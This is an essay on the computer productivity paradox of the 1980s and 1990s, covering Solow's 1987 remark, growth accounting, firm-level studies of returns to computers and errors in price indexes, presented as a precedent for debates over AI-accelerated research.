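# The computer productivity paradox as a precedent for disputes over AI-accelerated research

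## What was the computer productivity paradox?

The computer productivity paradox is the mismatch economists saw in the 1980s and 1990s between rapid growth in business investment in computers and slow growth in productivity. Productivity is what an economy produces relative to the labor and equipment used to produce it. US productivity growth dropped sharply around 1973 and did not return to its old rate over the next two decades, even as computers spread through offices and factories. Economists argued for more than ten years about the reason.

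The line that made the puzzle widely known comes from *We'd Better Watch Out*, a book review by Robert Solow that the New York Times Book Review printed on 12 July 1987. The book was *Manufacturing Matters*, by Stephen Cohen and John Zysman of the University of California. Solow taught economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and won the Nobel Prize later that year for his work on economic growth.

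Cohen and Zysman believed that programmable automation had revolutionized manufacturing and that American industry had failed to exploit it. They added that they did not need to show a break with past productivity growth, since results would depend on how well firms used the machines. Solow called this a "cop-out". He took it to mean that they, like everyone else, were somewhat embarrassed because "what everyone feels to have been a technological revolution" had come with slower productivity growth everywhere, including Japan. His next sentence is the one people remember: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics."

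In context, Solow's sentence is a complaint about evidence. He objected that two writers had announced a revolution but excused themselves from having to show it in the data. He did not argue that computers were useless, and he offered no theory of the slowdown.

The economic historian Paul David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, recalled that the paradox described in the remark became the leading economic puzzle of the late twentieth century "almost overnight". Ten years after the remark, a conference in Ottawa discussed the paradox as part of a project with more than forty researchers in nine countries. The proceedings, Sharpe, Nakamura and Diewert's *CSLS International Conference on Service Sector Productivity and the Productivity Paradox* (1997), run to 886 pages.

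### Two kinds of productivity

"Productivity" can refer to either of two statistics. Labour productivity is output per hour worked, adjusted for price changes. It rises when people work better, but also when they have more machines. Multifactor productivity compares output with labour and capital combined. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology*, which now prefers the name total factor productivity, describes its growth as the part of output growth not accounted for by growth in measured inputs.

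The method for calculating it is growth accounting, which Solow himself had introduced in 1957:

output growth = (capital's share × growth of capital) + (labour's share × growth of hours) + multifactor productivity growth

The shares are the fractions of income that go to each input. Nobody observes the last term directly, so statisticians calculate it by subtracting the other two from output growth. This is why economists also call it the residual.

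Suppose output grows 3% a year. Capital earns 30% of income and grows 4%, which contributes 1.2 percentage points. Labour earns the other 70% and hours grow 1%, which contributes 0.7. Together they account for 1.9 points, and the remaining 1.1 is multifactor productivity growth. Labour productivity grows 2%, because output grows 3% and hours grow 1%. Of those 2 points, 1.1 come from multifactor productivity growth and 0.9 from the extra capital behind each hour of work (capital grows 3 percentage points faster than hours, and its share is 30%).

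Economists study computers by splitting the capital term into computers and everything else. If computers generate 1% of income and their stock grows by 30% a year, they add 0.3 percentage points to annual growth.

These calculations assume that each input earns what it adds to output, as it would in perfectly competitive markets, and that doubling every input doubles output. If computers earned more than other equipment, or if one firm's computers helped another firm, the residual would include the excess. It would also include the effects of better management, economies of scale and any error in measuring output. Moses Abramovitz, one of the economists who discovered the residual in the 1950s, called it "a measure of our ignorance", a phrase Zvi Griliches (1994) repeated in his survey of the field, *Productivity, R&D, and the Data Constraint*.

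Computers add a further complication because they improve so fast. US statisticians handle this with a quality-adjusted price index, which treats a better machine at the same price as a price cut, so a faster computer enters the accounts as more capital. Jack Triplett pointed out in *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (1998) that better machines should therefore raise labour productivity but will not by themselves raise multifactor productivity. Solow's sentence does not specify which statistic he had in mind, but Triplett, a former chief economist of the agency that compiles the US national accounts, thought he must have meant multifactor productivity. On that reading, calculating how much computers add to output growth does not settle the paradox, because computers can add to output growth without raising multifactor productivity.

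### The slowdown and the spending

Both statistics slowed down. Triplett gave these figures for the United States, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics:

| Growth, % a year | 1948–73 | After 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Multifactor productivity | 1.9 | 0.2 |

At 2.9% a year, output per hour doubles in about 24 years. At 1.1% it takes about 63.

Labour productivity growth fell by 1.8 percentage points and multifactor productivity growth by 1.7, so nearly all of the loss was in the residual, the part of growth that nobody had fully explained. Extra equipment and skills went on adding about as much to output per hour as before. Griliches (2001), in *A Perspective on What We Know About the Sources of Productivity Growth*, observed that economists could now claim to account for all growth by the growth of inputs, and that this was a sad sort of victory: "The operation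 was successful but the patient died."

Other estimates differ in detail but also show a slowdown. *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, gives labour productivity growth of 3.4% a year for 1948–73 and 1.2% for 1979–97. Growth also slowed in other countries. In figures that Griliches cited, multifactor productivity growth fell between the 1960s and the 1970s by 4.5 percentage points in Japan, 3.3 in France and 2 in the United States. The slowdown outlasted two obvious possible causes, the oil shocks of the 1970s and the recession of the early 1980s. Using data published in 1998, David calculated that US labour productivity grew only 0.83% a year over 1988–96, half a percentage point slower than in the previous sixteen years.

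Meanwhile, computers' share of business spending on durable equipment, in current prices, rose from less than 1% in 1960 to 11% in 1992, according to Griliches. Growth was far faster after adjusting for quality. *Has the Surge in Computer Spending Fundamentally Changed the Economy?* (Haimowitz 1998, Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City) reports that computer spending grew over 26% a year from 1982 to 1996, while the whole economy grew less than 2.6% a year. *The Productivity Paradox of Information Technology* (Brynjolfsson 1993), a review of the early research, notes that total computing power in the United States had risen more than a hundredfold since 1970.

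The combination of more computers and slower productivity growth is weaker evidence against computers than it looks. Productivity growth fell abruptly in the early 1970s, before most of the computers existed. Personal computers did not have their own line in the official investment data until 1982. It is hard to see how computers could have caused the drop, and at most one could fairly ask why they had not reversed it. Brynjolfsson also found the link between more computers and slower growth unconvincing because too many other things affect the productivity of a whole economy.

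### Did computers pay, and why had growth slowed?

Triplett separated two questions that Solow's remark had combined. The first is whether computers paid off, or why output did not grow faster as firms bought more of them. The second is why productivity growth had fallen since 1973, and whether computers would revive it. He thought the remark resonated because of the slowdown.

Computers could have raised productivity growth even as national productivity growth slowed. Suppose they added 0.3 percentage points a year while higher energy prices and other problems subtracted 2. The statistics would show a slowdown of 1.7 points, and the computers' contribution would not be visible in the national total. *Issues in Science and Technology* described this as a missing counterfactual, because without knowing how productivity would have grown in a world without computers, we can't tell whether they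 slowed its growth or kept it from slowing further.

Griliches, a Harvard economist who had worked on the residual since the 1960s, objected to combining the question of the slowdown with the question of computers. In remarks to the Ottawa conference that Triplett quotes, he called the slowdown "a problem, but not a computer problem". He wanted to know whether it was real or an artefact of measurement, and whether it was permanent. If there was a paradox, he said, it concerned "what is happening to science, what is happening to inventiveness".

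Griliches had already treated the gains from computers and the productivity slowdown as separate questions in 1994. He had no real doubt that computers had brought gains, but he thought these were mostly invisible because the machines had gone to industries whose output is hard to measure. He still left the slowdown "largely unexplained".

People had a reason for treating the questions as one. Many economists hold that new technology reaches the workplace in new machines, and information technology (computers, software and communications equipment) was the kind of machinery on which spending was growing. By 1997 information-processing equipment made up about 34% of business equipment investment, compared with 22% for industrial machinery. On that view, any technological revolution under way had to be coming through information technology. Triplett doubted that new machines are the only source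 of productivity growth, partly because of the quality adjustment described above.

Griliches seems to have been right about the cause of the slowdown, if only because of the dates. But his objection does not refute the milder complaint that, if computers mattered as much as people felt they did, some recovery should have been visible by the early 1990s.

Triplett suspected that the feeling of rapid change, which is where Solow had started, came from counting new products rather than looking at how fast their number was growing. The average American grocery store carried about 2,200 products in 1948, 9,000 in 1972 and 19,000 in 1994. Stores added more products after 1972 than before, but the range had quadrupled in the first 24 years and only about doubled in the next 22. Productivity statistics measure growth rates, so new products would have to arrive at a faster proportional rate than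 before to raise them. No one had done the historical research to find out whether they did.

### The rival explanations

Brynjolfsson sorted the explanations into four kinds, David into three and Triplett into seven. With the overlaps removed, they come to this:

- Computers were too small a part of the capital stock to move national growth much, the answer of Oliner and Sichel (1994), in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited*.
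- Official price indexes exaggerated the fall in computer prices, so that part of the investment boom was an illusion.
- Most computers went to industries such as finance and insurance, where statisticians measure output badly.
- Some of the benefits, such as convenience and pleasanter work, never enter the statistics.
- The gains were coming but would take decades, as they had with electricity.
- Computers pay only after complementary investment, meaning spending on training, new procedures and reorganisation, and most of that still lay ahead.
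- Firms that bought computers gained at the expense of other firms, with no net benefit to the economy.
- Firms wasted much of the money on failed projects, needless upgrades and systems they managed badly.
- There was no paradox, because people had mistaken a large number of innovations for a fast rate of innovation.

Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they imply different futures. If the gains were just late, productivity growth would eventually pick up. If firms were wasting money on computers, more spending would bring little. If the fault lay in measurement, the statistics could stay flat however well firms did. The revival of US productivity growth after 1995 therefore mattered a good deal to the argument.

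AI-accelerated research is research, here mainly on AI itself, that advances faster because AI systems do part of the work. The current dispute over it starts much like the one over computers. Many people who work with the technology feel that something large has changed, while others ask where the change appears in any measure of progress and how much of it AI caused. Economists argued about computers in print, with dated estimates, so readers can check who changed their mind and when. It is less clear how well that dispute serves as a guide, because AI research has no agreed counterpart to output per hour and moves much faster than a national economy.

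## Did companies that bought computers become more productive?

Company data offered a better test of computers than national statistics did. Some companies bought many computers and others bought few, so if computers raised productivity, the heavy buyers should have produced more from the same labour, equipment and materials.

In the 1980s, researchers began studying whether companies that bought computers became more productive, and their early results were mostly discouraging. Attewell's *Information Technology and the Productivity Paradox* (1994) reviewed about a dozen studies of companies, industries and whole sectors, and concluded that none had documented a substantial effect on productivity.

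### The early studies

Gary Loveman (1988) studied 60 business units, mostly large manufacturing divisions of American and European companies, over roughly five years from 1978. He estimated a production function, an equation relating output to inputs, to find how much output rose when a unit added information technology and everything else stayed the same. Brynjolfsson reports that the increase was about zero in almost every group of units, and Loveman himself described the data as unequivocal.

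Loveman's results were much less clear than that. The 60 units belonged to only 20 companies. Brynjolfsson and Hitt (1993), in *New Evidence on the Returns to Information Systems*, pointed out that the 95% confidence interval for the return implied by his estimates was wider than plus or minus 300%. His data were therefore compatible with a dollar of computers either adding three dollars of output a year or reducing output by three dollars. A later reanalysis of the same data, *The information technology productivity paradox revisited* (1997), reports a significant positive effect. It attributes Loveman's result to the price index he used to convert IT spending into a quantity of equipment.

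Morrison and Berndt (1991), in *Assessing the Productivity of Information Technology Equipment in U.S. Manufacturing Industries*, studied industries instead of companies, using annual data on 14 manufacturing industries from 1952 to 1986. For each industry, they estimated how much one more unit of high-tech equipment would save in labour, energy and materials, and divided this by the yearly cost of holding the equipment. A ratio below one means that the industry had bought too much. The average ratio for 1986 was 0.79, which is the source of the finding that a dollar of IT returned only 80 cents.

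The 0.79 average leaves out five industries with extreme values. With all 14 included it is 0.90, and the individual ratios run from −1.80 in furniture to 4.96 in machinery. In six of the 14 industries the equipment returned more than it cost. Morrison and Berndt's category covered photocopiers, communications equipment and scientific instruments as well as computers, and their census data excluded central offices and marketing departments, where many of the computers probably were. But they also left out the expected fall in equipment prices, a cost to the owner that would have lowered the ratio. Even at face value, 0.79 means that the savings covered about four fifths of the cost, which is evidence of overspending rather than of useless machines.

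Stephen Roach, an economist at the investment bank Morgan Stanley, compared information workers (office staff) with production workers. Between the mid-1970s and 1986, output per production worker rose by 16.9% while output per information worker fell by 6.6%, although companies were spending heavily on office computers. In *Technology and the Services Sector*, Roach wrote that the services sector had "little to show for its spending binge on technology".

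Roach's figures depend on how many workers of each kind companies employ, and computers can change that. Brynjolfsson gave the example of a company whose scheduling software lets it replace two truckers with one clerk. Suppose it starts with 10 truckers and 5 clerks who deliver 150 loads a day, and ends with 8 truckers and 6 clerks who deliver the same 150. Output per trucker rises by 25% and output per clerk falls by 17%, which is the pattern Roach found. But output per worker rises by 7% because of the software. Roach's figures could not rule out that this had happened across the economy, though the example doesn't show that it did. He also relied on official figures for service output, which many economists distrusted.

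Paul Strassmann (1990) found no correlation between IT spending and return on investment in 38 service companies that the magazine Computerworld had surveyed. The sample was small, and a simple correlation does not account for other differences between companies. Return on investment also measures profit, and a company can become more productive but pass the whole gain on to its customers through lower prices. Attewell reports that Strassmann also surveyed 292 mostly manufacturing businesses, using a performance measure he had designed for the purpose, and again found no relationship.

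Computers made up only about 1% of companies' expenses in most of the data from the early company studies, so ordinary differences between companies could easily hide the computers' effect on productivity. Attewell warned that a sample of about 40 might produce an estimate of zero just because the sample was too small.

### A larger sample

Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt, both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, circulated their working paper in March 1993 and published the final version as *Paradox Lost?* in the journal Management Science in 1996. Their data came from annual surveys in which large American companies reported their computers and their spending on information systems. The sample covered 367 companies between 1987 and 1991 and had 1,121 observations, each covering one company in one year. These companies produced about $1.8 trillion of output in 1991. Because Brynjolfsson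 and Hitt knew the companies' names, they could add figures on sales, capital and expenses from published accounts.

They used a standard production function:

Q = A × C^β₁ × K^β₂ × S^β₃ × L^β₄

Here Q is output, C is computer capital, K is other capital, S is spending on information systems staff and L is all other labour and expenses. A allows for differences between years and industries. The exponent β₁ is the percentage by which output rises when a company has 1% more computer capital and the same amount of everything else. Multiplying β₁ by the ratio of output to computer capital gives the return on each dollar of computers. If a company's computers are worth 1% of its yearly output and β₁ is 0.006, another dollar of computers adds 60 cents of output a year.

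Brynjolfsson and Hitt estimated that computer capital returned 58% a year in manufacturing, and 81% in manufacturing and services together. These are gross returns, before subtracting the cost of owning the machines. They rejected the hypotheses that computers added nothing to output and that computers returned no more than other capital. They concluded that the paradox had disappeared by 1991, at least among the companies in their sample.

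Even at an 81% return, computers added very little to a company's total output. Lichtenberg (1993), in *The Output Contributions of Computer Equipment and Personnel*, quotes a typical estimate of 0.0061 for β₁, the elasticity of output with respect to computers. At that value, a company with twice as many computers as an otherwise identical rival produces about 0.4% more. A sample of 40 or 60 businesses is too small to detect that difference reliably. Stolarick, in *IT Spending and Firm Productivity*, also attributed the conflicting early results to sample size, and added that the mix of industries in a sample matters because the effect of IT varies between industries.

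Brynjolfsson and Hitt used much the same equations as their predecessors and credited their new result to larger and more recent data. Earlier samples may have been too small to reveal gains that computers had been producing for years, or computers may have begun to raise productivity only once companies had learned to use them. The reanalysis of Loveman's data favours the first explanation, since it finds gains around 1980. Brynjolfsson and Hitt also found that the contribution of information systems hardly varied from year to year, although five years is a short time in which to see a change.

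Company data also avoid some of the problems with measuring output. Suppose a retailer uses computers to offer more choice and faster service. Official price indexes tend to miss such improvements, so the measured output of the whole industry may not rise. But customers will prefer this retailer to its rivals, and the difference will appear in its sales. For this reason, Lichtenberg, an economist at Columbia University, compared companies within the same industry and year. An error in the industry's price index doesn't distort that comparison, as long as the error is the same for every company.

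His own study covered 1988–91 and added a second source of data, a survey by the magazine InformationWeek, to the one Brynjolfsson and Hitt had used. He too found that computers earned a higher return than other capital.

### Were companies wasting money, or taking it from each other?

If companies were wasting their money on computers, those that bought more should have been no more productive than the rest. Brynjolfsson described several ways managers might waste this money. They might buy computers for their own benefit rather than the company's, build inefficient systems, or follow rules of thumb from before computers were common. In 1960 it was sensible to collect all the readily available information before making a decision, but a manager who did so thirty years later could be overwhelmed by it.

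The results for large companies are strong evidence against waste as a general explanation, because the average company got a good deal of output for its money. Some companies probably did waste their money. Cron and Sobol (1983), who studied 138 medical supply wholesalers, found that the heaviest computer users did either very well or very badly. Dedrick, Gurbaxani and Kraemer (2003) reviewed more than 50 studies in *Information Technology and Economic Performance* and also stressed how widely the results vary from company to company.

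Redistribution is harder to rule out. A company may use computers to take business from its competitors, much as it might use advertising. Market research can work this way, and so can early information about the weather or demand, which makes money for whoever has it first even if nobody produces more. Redistribution would produce gains for individual companies but none for the economy, so it is compatible with Brynjolfsson and Hitt's positive result. They acknowledged that companies may use information systems to win customers from one another without increasing their industry's total sales.

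There are still reasons to doubt that redistribution explains most of the gain. A company that wins customers from a rival usually needs more labour and materials to serve them, which the production function already counts as inputs. Winning customers would therefore raise measured productivity mainly when the company had idle capacity or could charge higher prices. Companies that gained at their rivals' expense should also have become more profitable. Dedrick and colleagues report that Hitt and Brynjolfsson found in 1996 that IT raised productivity and benefited consumers but did not necessarily raise profits. The two suggested that competition had forced companies to pass the gains on to customers through lower prices, rather than profit at their rivals' expense.

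This evidence isn't conclusive. Dedrick and colleagues think it likely that IT affects profits but that the available methods could not detect the effect. Economists needed figures for whole industries or the whole economy to find out whether the gains of individual companies added up to a gain for everyone. In the mid-1990s, national productivity growth was still slow.

### Successful companies and high returns

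A well-run company is likely to be more productive than its rivals and to have more money to spend on computers, so computers could appear to have made it productive when they had not. In Brynjolfsson and Hitt's sample, returns to computers were highest in companies with high shareholder returns and high returns on equity. This could be because well-run companies used computers better, or because having computers was just a sign of a well-run company.

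Brynjolfsson and Hitt took up this problem in a 1995 paper by allowing for "firm effects", the lasting differences between companies, such as a strong brand or good management. According to Dedrick and colleagues, these differences could account for as much as half of the benefit that earlier work had credited to IT. The rest of the effect was still positive and statistically significant. But this adjustment only deals with advantages that last. It would not correct for a company that had one very good year and spent the proceeds on computers. Lichtenberg tried to make the same adjustment but did not report the results because his data covered too few years to give reasonable estimates.

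The size of the returns was suspicious in itself. If another dollar of computers really brought in 81 cents a year, companies should have gone on buying until the return fell. Part of the answer is that computers are expensive to own, because they lose value so quickly. Using estimates for 1960–90 from Lau and Tokutsu (1992), Lichtenberg calculated what a dollar's worth of equipment costs its owner each year:

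| Yearly cost, cents per dollar of equipment | Computers | Other capital |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | 7 | 7 |
| Depreciation | 20 | 5 |
| Loss from falling prices (minus: gain from rising prices) | 15 | −5 |
| Total | 42 | 7 |

A dollar of computers has to earn six times as much as a dollar of other capital just to cover its cost. Lichtenberg objected that Brynjolfsson and Hitt had ignored this difference and so exaggerated the advantage of computers. In the estimate he quoted, computers contributed 13% as much to output as other capital did, while their cost alone would justify about 8.5%. Computers still returned more than other capital after costs, but he warned that the difference might not be statistically significant. Dedrick and colleagues report that Brynjolfsson and Hitt subtracted these costs in the 1996 version and still found that computers earned more than other investments.

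If firm effects account for half of an 81% return, about 40% is left, which is close to the 42 cents that a dollar of computers costs each year. This calculation is rough, since the figures come from different estimates and half is the upper end of the range. But it suggests that computers may have added enough output to cover their cost, without earning the extraordinary profit that the first figures implied.

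Some other estimates are hard to take literally. Lichtenberg calculated that one information systems employee could replace six other employees without loss of output. It seems more likely that companies with many such employees had other advantages that his data did not include. Dedrick and colleagues suggest further reasons returns might look high: investment in IT may be riskier than other investment, new systems take time to install, and most studies leave out the cost of training and reorganisation. They warn against concluding that companies were buying too few computers.

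### Who changed their mind?

National figures could hardly have shown whether companies were wasting their money on computers. Brynjolfsson had calculated that any return on IT between −20% and +40% would have changed US economic growth by no more than about 0.1 percentage points a year, so a disastrous investment would have looked almost the same as a very good one. Brynjolfsson and Hitt quoted Herbert Simon, another Nobel laureate in economics, who wrote in 1984 that when the errors in the data are as large as the effect, economists should "secure new kinds of data at the micro level". Brynjolfsson and Hitt had such data by early 1993, more than two years before national productivity growth picked up.

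The evidence spread slowly, partly because academic publishing is slow. Brynjolfsson's review of the earlier research, finished in September 1992, left the question open. It appeared in print in December 1993, nine months after he and Hitt had first circulated evidence that pointed to an answer. In a volume published in 1994, Attewell still advised giving "tentative credence" to the paradox. By 2003 Dedrick and colleagues could report that nearly all major company studies since the mid-1990s had found positive and significant returns. Those studies used data from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s, so this conclusion did not depend on the boom that followed.

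The new studies did not persuade Roach. In *No Productivity Boom for Workers*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he argued that the debate was really about whether computers helped white-collar workers, about 85% of whom worked in services. The studies did not fully address his objection, because they covered large companies, many of them manufacturers, and could not explain why measured productivity in services as a whole had grown so slowly.

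## Were the gains too small or too badly measured to show?

By the mid-1990s economists had good evidence that computers paid off in large companies, but the national statistics still showed slow productivity growth. Both could be true if computers were too small a part of the economy to move the national figures, or if they produced gains that statisticians failed to record.

### A small share of capital

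Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, used growth accounting in 1994 to calculate how much computers had contributed to output growth. In the figures Triplett took from their paper, computing equipment earned only 0.9% of income in 1993. It added 0.09 percentage points a year to growth in the 1970s and 0.21 points a year in 1980–92, when output grew 2.27% a year.

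Jorgenson and Stiroh (1995) valued capital differently in *Computers And Growth* but reached a similar answer. They gave Triplett updated figures that put the contribution at 0.15 points a year in 1979–85 and 0.12 in 1990–96.

Oliner and Sichel put computers at 2.0% of the capital stock. Jorgenson and Stiroh, who also counted land and consumers' durable goods as capital, put them at 0.5%. Computers made up 11% of equipment spending in 1992, but companies replaced them every few years, so the purchases never accumulated into a large stock.

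The contribution remains small under wider definitions. All information-processing equipment, which includes telephone systems and photocopiers, added 0.35 percentage points a year to growth in 1980–92. Computer hardware, software and the associated labour added 0.40 points a year in 1987–93. Even the larger figure is less than a quarter of the 1.8-point fall in labour productivity growth after 1973.

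The result also doesn't depend on a low estimate of what computers earned. The method assumes that every kind of capital earns the same return after costs. Oliner and Sichel (2000) calculated in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* that this meant a return of 68% before costs for personal computers in 1997. In their earlier paper, they had also tried the even higher returns that some economists suggested, which raised the contribution from 0.2 points to 0.3 or 0.4. They later summed up their 1994 conclusion by saying that there had been no puzzle, "just unrealistic expectations".

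Brynjolfsson had made a simpler estimate two years before Oliner and Sichel. The country's stock of IT was worth about 10% of gross national product (GNP), a measure of national output. If the stock returned 20% a year, output was 2% higher than it would have been without IT (10% × 20%). But the stock had taken about 30 years to build, so the gain came to about 0.07 percentage points a year (2 ÷ 30, which his paper gives as 0.06). A return of 60%, closer to the gross returns in the company studies, would give 0.2 points, close to Oliner and Sichel's figure. By his estimate, the average white-collar worker had about $10,000 of IT, which at a 20% return produced $2,000 a year, compared with about $100,000 for the worker's salary and overheads.

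On this account, companies bought computers because the price had collapsed, and used them in place of labour and other equipment. According to Issues in Science and Technology, the eight American industries that used computers most increased their stock of computers by nearly 20% a year between 1973 and 1991, while their hours of work grew less than 3% a year. Such substitution raises output per hour but not multifactor productivity.

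Computers' small share of the economy could explain why they had not restored the old rate of growth, but not why growth had slowed in the first place. If that was the reason, their effect should have become visible as the stock of computers grew. Brynjolfsson wrote in 1992 that, if computers were productive, changes in GNP should become noticeable "in the near future".

### More new products, or a faster rate?

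Many people found such small numbers hard to believe because they saw new products everywhere. Besides his grocery-store figures, Triplett gave a hypothetical example of how that impression can mislead. Suppose an economy has 100 products, 10 of them new this year, and all productivity growth comes from new products. To keep productivity growing at the same rate, companies must introduce 11 new products next year and 12 the year after. After ten years they need 26 a year, and after twenty years 67 (Triplett's paper has 62, but growth of 10% a year gives 67). Someone who counted 26 new products where there had once been 10 might well believe that innovation had accelerated, though the increase was only enough to keep productivity growth steady.

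New products also differ in importance. Those of the 1990s had to matter as much as cars and household appliances had in the 1920s and 1930s, or there had to be more of them. Triplett compared the cheap Australian wine in American shops with the fresh sea fish that railways first brought to inland England in the nineteenth century. Because English households had so few goods to choose from, the fish may have been the larger proportional gain, though he did not claim to know. His argument removes one reason for thinking that progress had sped up, but it is not evidence that progress hadn't.

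### How a missed improvement becomes inflation

The gains could also have been larger than these estimates and still not have shown up in the national accounts. Statisticians mostly observe the dollar value of companies' sales. They estimate output growth by dividing sales by a price index, so an index that rises too fast makes output appear to grow too slowly.

A hypothetical hotel sells 1,000 nights a year at $100 each. It buys a reservation system that speeds up booking and check-in. Guests value the faster service at $10 a night, and the hotel raises its price to $110. It still sells 1,000 nights with the same staff, so its sales rise from $100,000 to $110,000. A price index that treats the rooms as unchanged would record 10% inflation, so measured output and productivity would not grow. A quality-adjusted index would record no inflation, so measured output and productivity would both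 rise by 10%.

Computers were especially likely to cause this error, because managers said they bought them for better quality, more variety and faster service. Brynjolfsson gave the example of a clothing manufacturer that starts making shirts in more colours and sizes. Customers may prefer the choice, but each shirt costs more to make, so the manufacturer appears less productive than a rival that makes one shirt in one size.

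### Did official figures exaggerate the fall in computer prices?

Statisticians had largely solved this problem for one product, the computer itself. Until 1986 the US national accounts treated computer prices as constant. That year the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the accounts, introduced a hedonic index based on joint work with IBM. A hedonic index uses the prices of many models to estimate how much buyers pay for extra speed and memory. When a new model replaces an old one, statisticians can then subtract the part of its price due to the improvement and count any remaining difference from the old model's price as a price change.

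Adjusting for computing power makes a large difference to measured computer prices. Baily and Gordon (1988), in *The Productivity Slowdown, Measurement Issues, and the Explosion of Computer Power*, compared two IBM machines that each cost about half a million dollars, one introduced in 1960 and the other in 1984. The newer one had 1,452 times the calculating power, so the cost of a calculation had fallen by about 26% a year while the price of a machine had stayed about the same.

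The new index made computer manufacturers look extraordinarily productive. Griliches reported that the index accounted for about a third of the apparent recovery in manufacturing productivity in the 1980s. The same statistics showed little improvement in the industries that used computers. Baily and Gordon asked where the "black hole" was that the machines were disappearing into.

Edward Denison, a pioneer of growth accounting, thought that the price index for computers fell too fast. If he was right, the accounts overstated how much computing power companies had bought, and so overstated both computer makers' output and computer users' capital. Some of the productivity gain recorded in making computers would then belong to the companies that used them. This might help to locate the missing gains, but it would make the slowdown worse, because real investment and national output would also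 have grown more slowly than the accounts showed, in years when productivity growth was already poor.

Denison was suspicious partly because no other official price had fallen so fast. Triplett replied that other prices had fallen as fast, but nobody had published them. Researchers had since found similar falls for CT scanners and early cars, and even steeper ones for semiconductors. Denison also objected on principle, because he wanted capital to measure what people had saved and invested, with the effects of new knowledge shown separately. Baily and Gordon calculated that his method, applied in full, would turn a 120% rise in the machinery industry's output between 1973 and 1986 into a 2% fall.

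Ordinary users complained that they had used perhaps a quarter of their old computer's capacity, now used a tenth of the new one's, and typed letters no faster. Triplett answered that companies had still bought and paid for the capacity. One would also expect idle machines when computing becomes cheap. Another critic, Paul McCarthy, argued in 1997 that software was getting cheaper more slowly than hardware, so a price index based on hardware alone must fall too fast. Triplett showed that the index instead fell too slowly, because it made no allowance for better software and so missed part of the improvement that buyers received.

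Baily and Gordon did find one real exaggeration of growth, which came from how BEA combined prices rather than from the computer price index. BEA valued each year's output at 1982 prices, so a computer built in 1988 counted for what its computing power would have cost in 1982, far more than buyers paid for it. Baily and Gordon estimated that this added 0.8 percentage points to real GNP growth in the year to mid-1988. By 1994, according to Griliches, BEA had largely fixed the problem.

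Griliches accepted the computer price index but complained that no other high-tech product had one like it, and he showed how this could distort estimates of the return on research. Using data on 143 manufacturing industries, he estimated that a dollar of research and development had returned 36 cents a year over 1973–89. When he left out the computer industry, the figure fell to 13 cents, which looked like evidence that research had become less productive. He then made similar price adjustments for electronic components and drugs, and corrected the figures for the computer industry's purchases of parts. For 1978–89 this raised the return outside the computer industry from about 12 cents to 35, which showed that the apparent decline depended on which industries had good price indexes.

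### Where the computers went

Griliches argued that most of the gains from computers did not show up in the statistics because most computers went to industries whose output was hard to measure. He imagined a scale of measurability with wheat at one end and lawyers' services at the other. He considered agriculture, mining, manufacturing, transport and utilities reasonably measurable, but their share of national output fell from 49% in 1947 to 31% in 1990. In 1992 about 72% of investment in computers went to construction, trade, finance, insurance, real estate and other services, where he thought the figures were little better than when the national accounts began.

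Banking is an example of how bad the figures could be. BEA estimated the growth of bank output from the growth of bank employment, so measured output per worker could hardly change, whatever the banks did. It did not grow at all between 1948 and 1973, and grew 0.05% a year from 1973 to 1987. But banking industry surveys cited by Baily and Gordon found that cheques processed per hour of work had risen from 265 in 1971 to 825 in 1986.

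BEA's method for insurance was stranger, because it adjusted for inflation using the price of medical care. Baily and Gordon gave the example of a medical policy that costs $100, of which $90 pays for nine visits to a doctor and $10 stays with the insurer. Some years later, a visit costs $50 instead of $10, and the same policy costs $465, of which $450 pays for the nine visits and $15 stays with the insurer. Because the price of medical care has risen fivefold, BEA's method divides the insurer's $15 by five and gets $3. The insurer's recorded output has fallen by 70%, even though it does the same work as before.

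Statisticians made a simpler mistake with air travel by overlooking discount fares. The official index almost tripled between 1972 and 1986, while the fare passengers actually paid per mile rose by about 60%.

Baily and Gordon could not measure all the errors in finance, insurance and real estate, so they made a rough calculation from assumed ones:

| Growth missed, percentage points a year | Before 1973 | After 1973 |
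|---|---|---|
| Banks, securities firms and other finance | 2 | 3 |
| Insurance | 1 | 2 |
| Real estate | 2, from 1965 only | 2 |
| Whole sector | 1.1 | 2.3 |

Baily and Gordon offered the 2.3 points only as an order of magnitude and introduced each assumption with "suppose", though Brynjolfsson later cited the figure as a revision to the sector's productivity growth. They also assumed that statisticians had already been missing 1.1 points a year before 1973, so only the other 1.2 points could help explain the slowdown. In the official figures, growth in output per worker in this sector had fallen by 1.8 points, so an increase of 1.2 points in the error would explain about two thirds of that fall.

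### Had the errors grown?

The same subtraction applies to the whole economy. Suppose statisticians missed one percentage point of labour productivity growth a year both before and after 1973. The true rates would be 3.9% and 2.1% instead of 2.9% and 1.1%, but the slowdown would still be 1.8 points. Measurement error can explain a slowdown only if the error grew. The error could have grown because the statistics for particular industries got worse, or because badly measured industries became a larger part of the economy. Economists applied the same test to the slowdown that began after 2004.

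The best-known estimate of the error came in 1996 from the Boskin Commission, a panel of economists that reviewed the US consumer price index. It concluded that the index overstated inflation by 1.1 percentage points a year, of which Triplett attributed about 0.4 to consumer services. Statisticians use parts of this index to adjust consumer spending for inflation, so they would have understated the growth of real consumption. But the estimate was for then-recent years, and the error could help explain the slowdown only if the index had been more accurate before 1973.

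A large measurement error can still fail this test. Robert Gordon collected more than 25,000 prices from mail-order catalogues, used-car guides and other sources to build new price indexes for durable goods. His indexes implied that official figures had understated the growth of private output by 0.23 percentage points a year in 1947–73 and by almost the same amount, 0.26 points, in 1973–83.

To explain the missing gains, a measurement error must also affect the national total. If statisticians understate how much freight railways carry for factories, railways look less productive than they are and factories look more productive. The total does not change, because it counts only final sales. Banks, airlines and consultants also sell much of their output to other businesses, and errors in measuring those sales do not change the total either.

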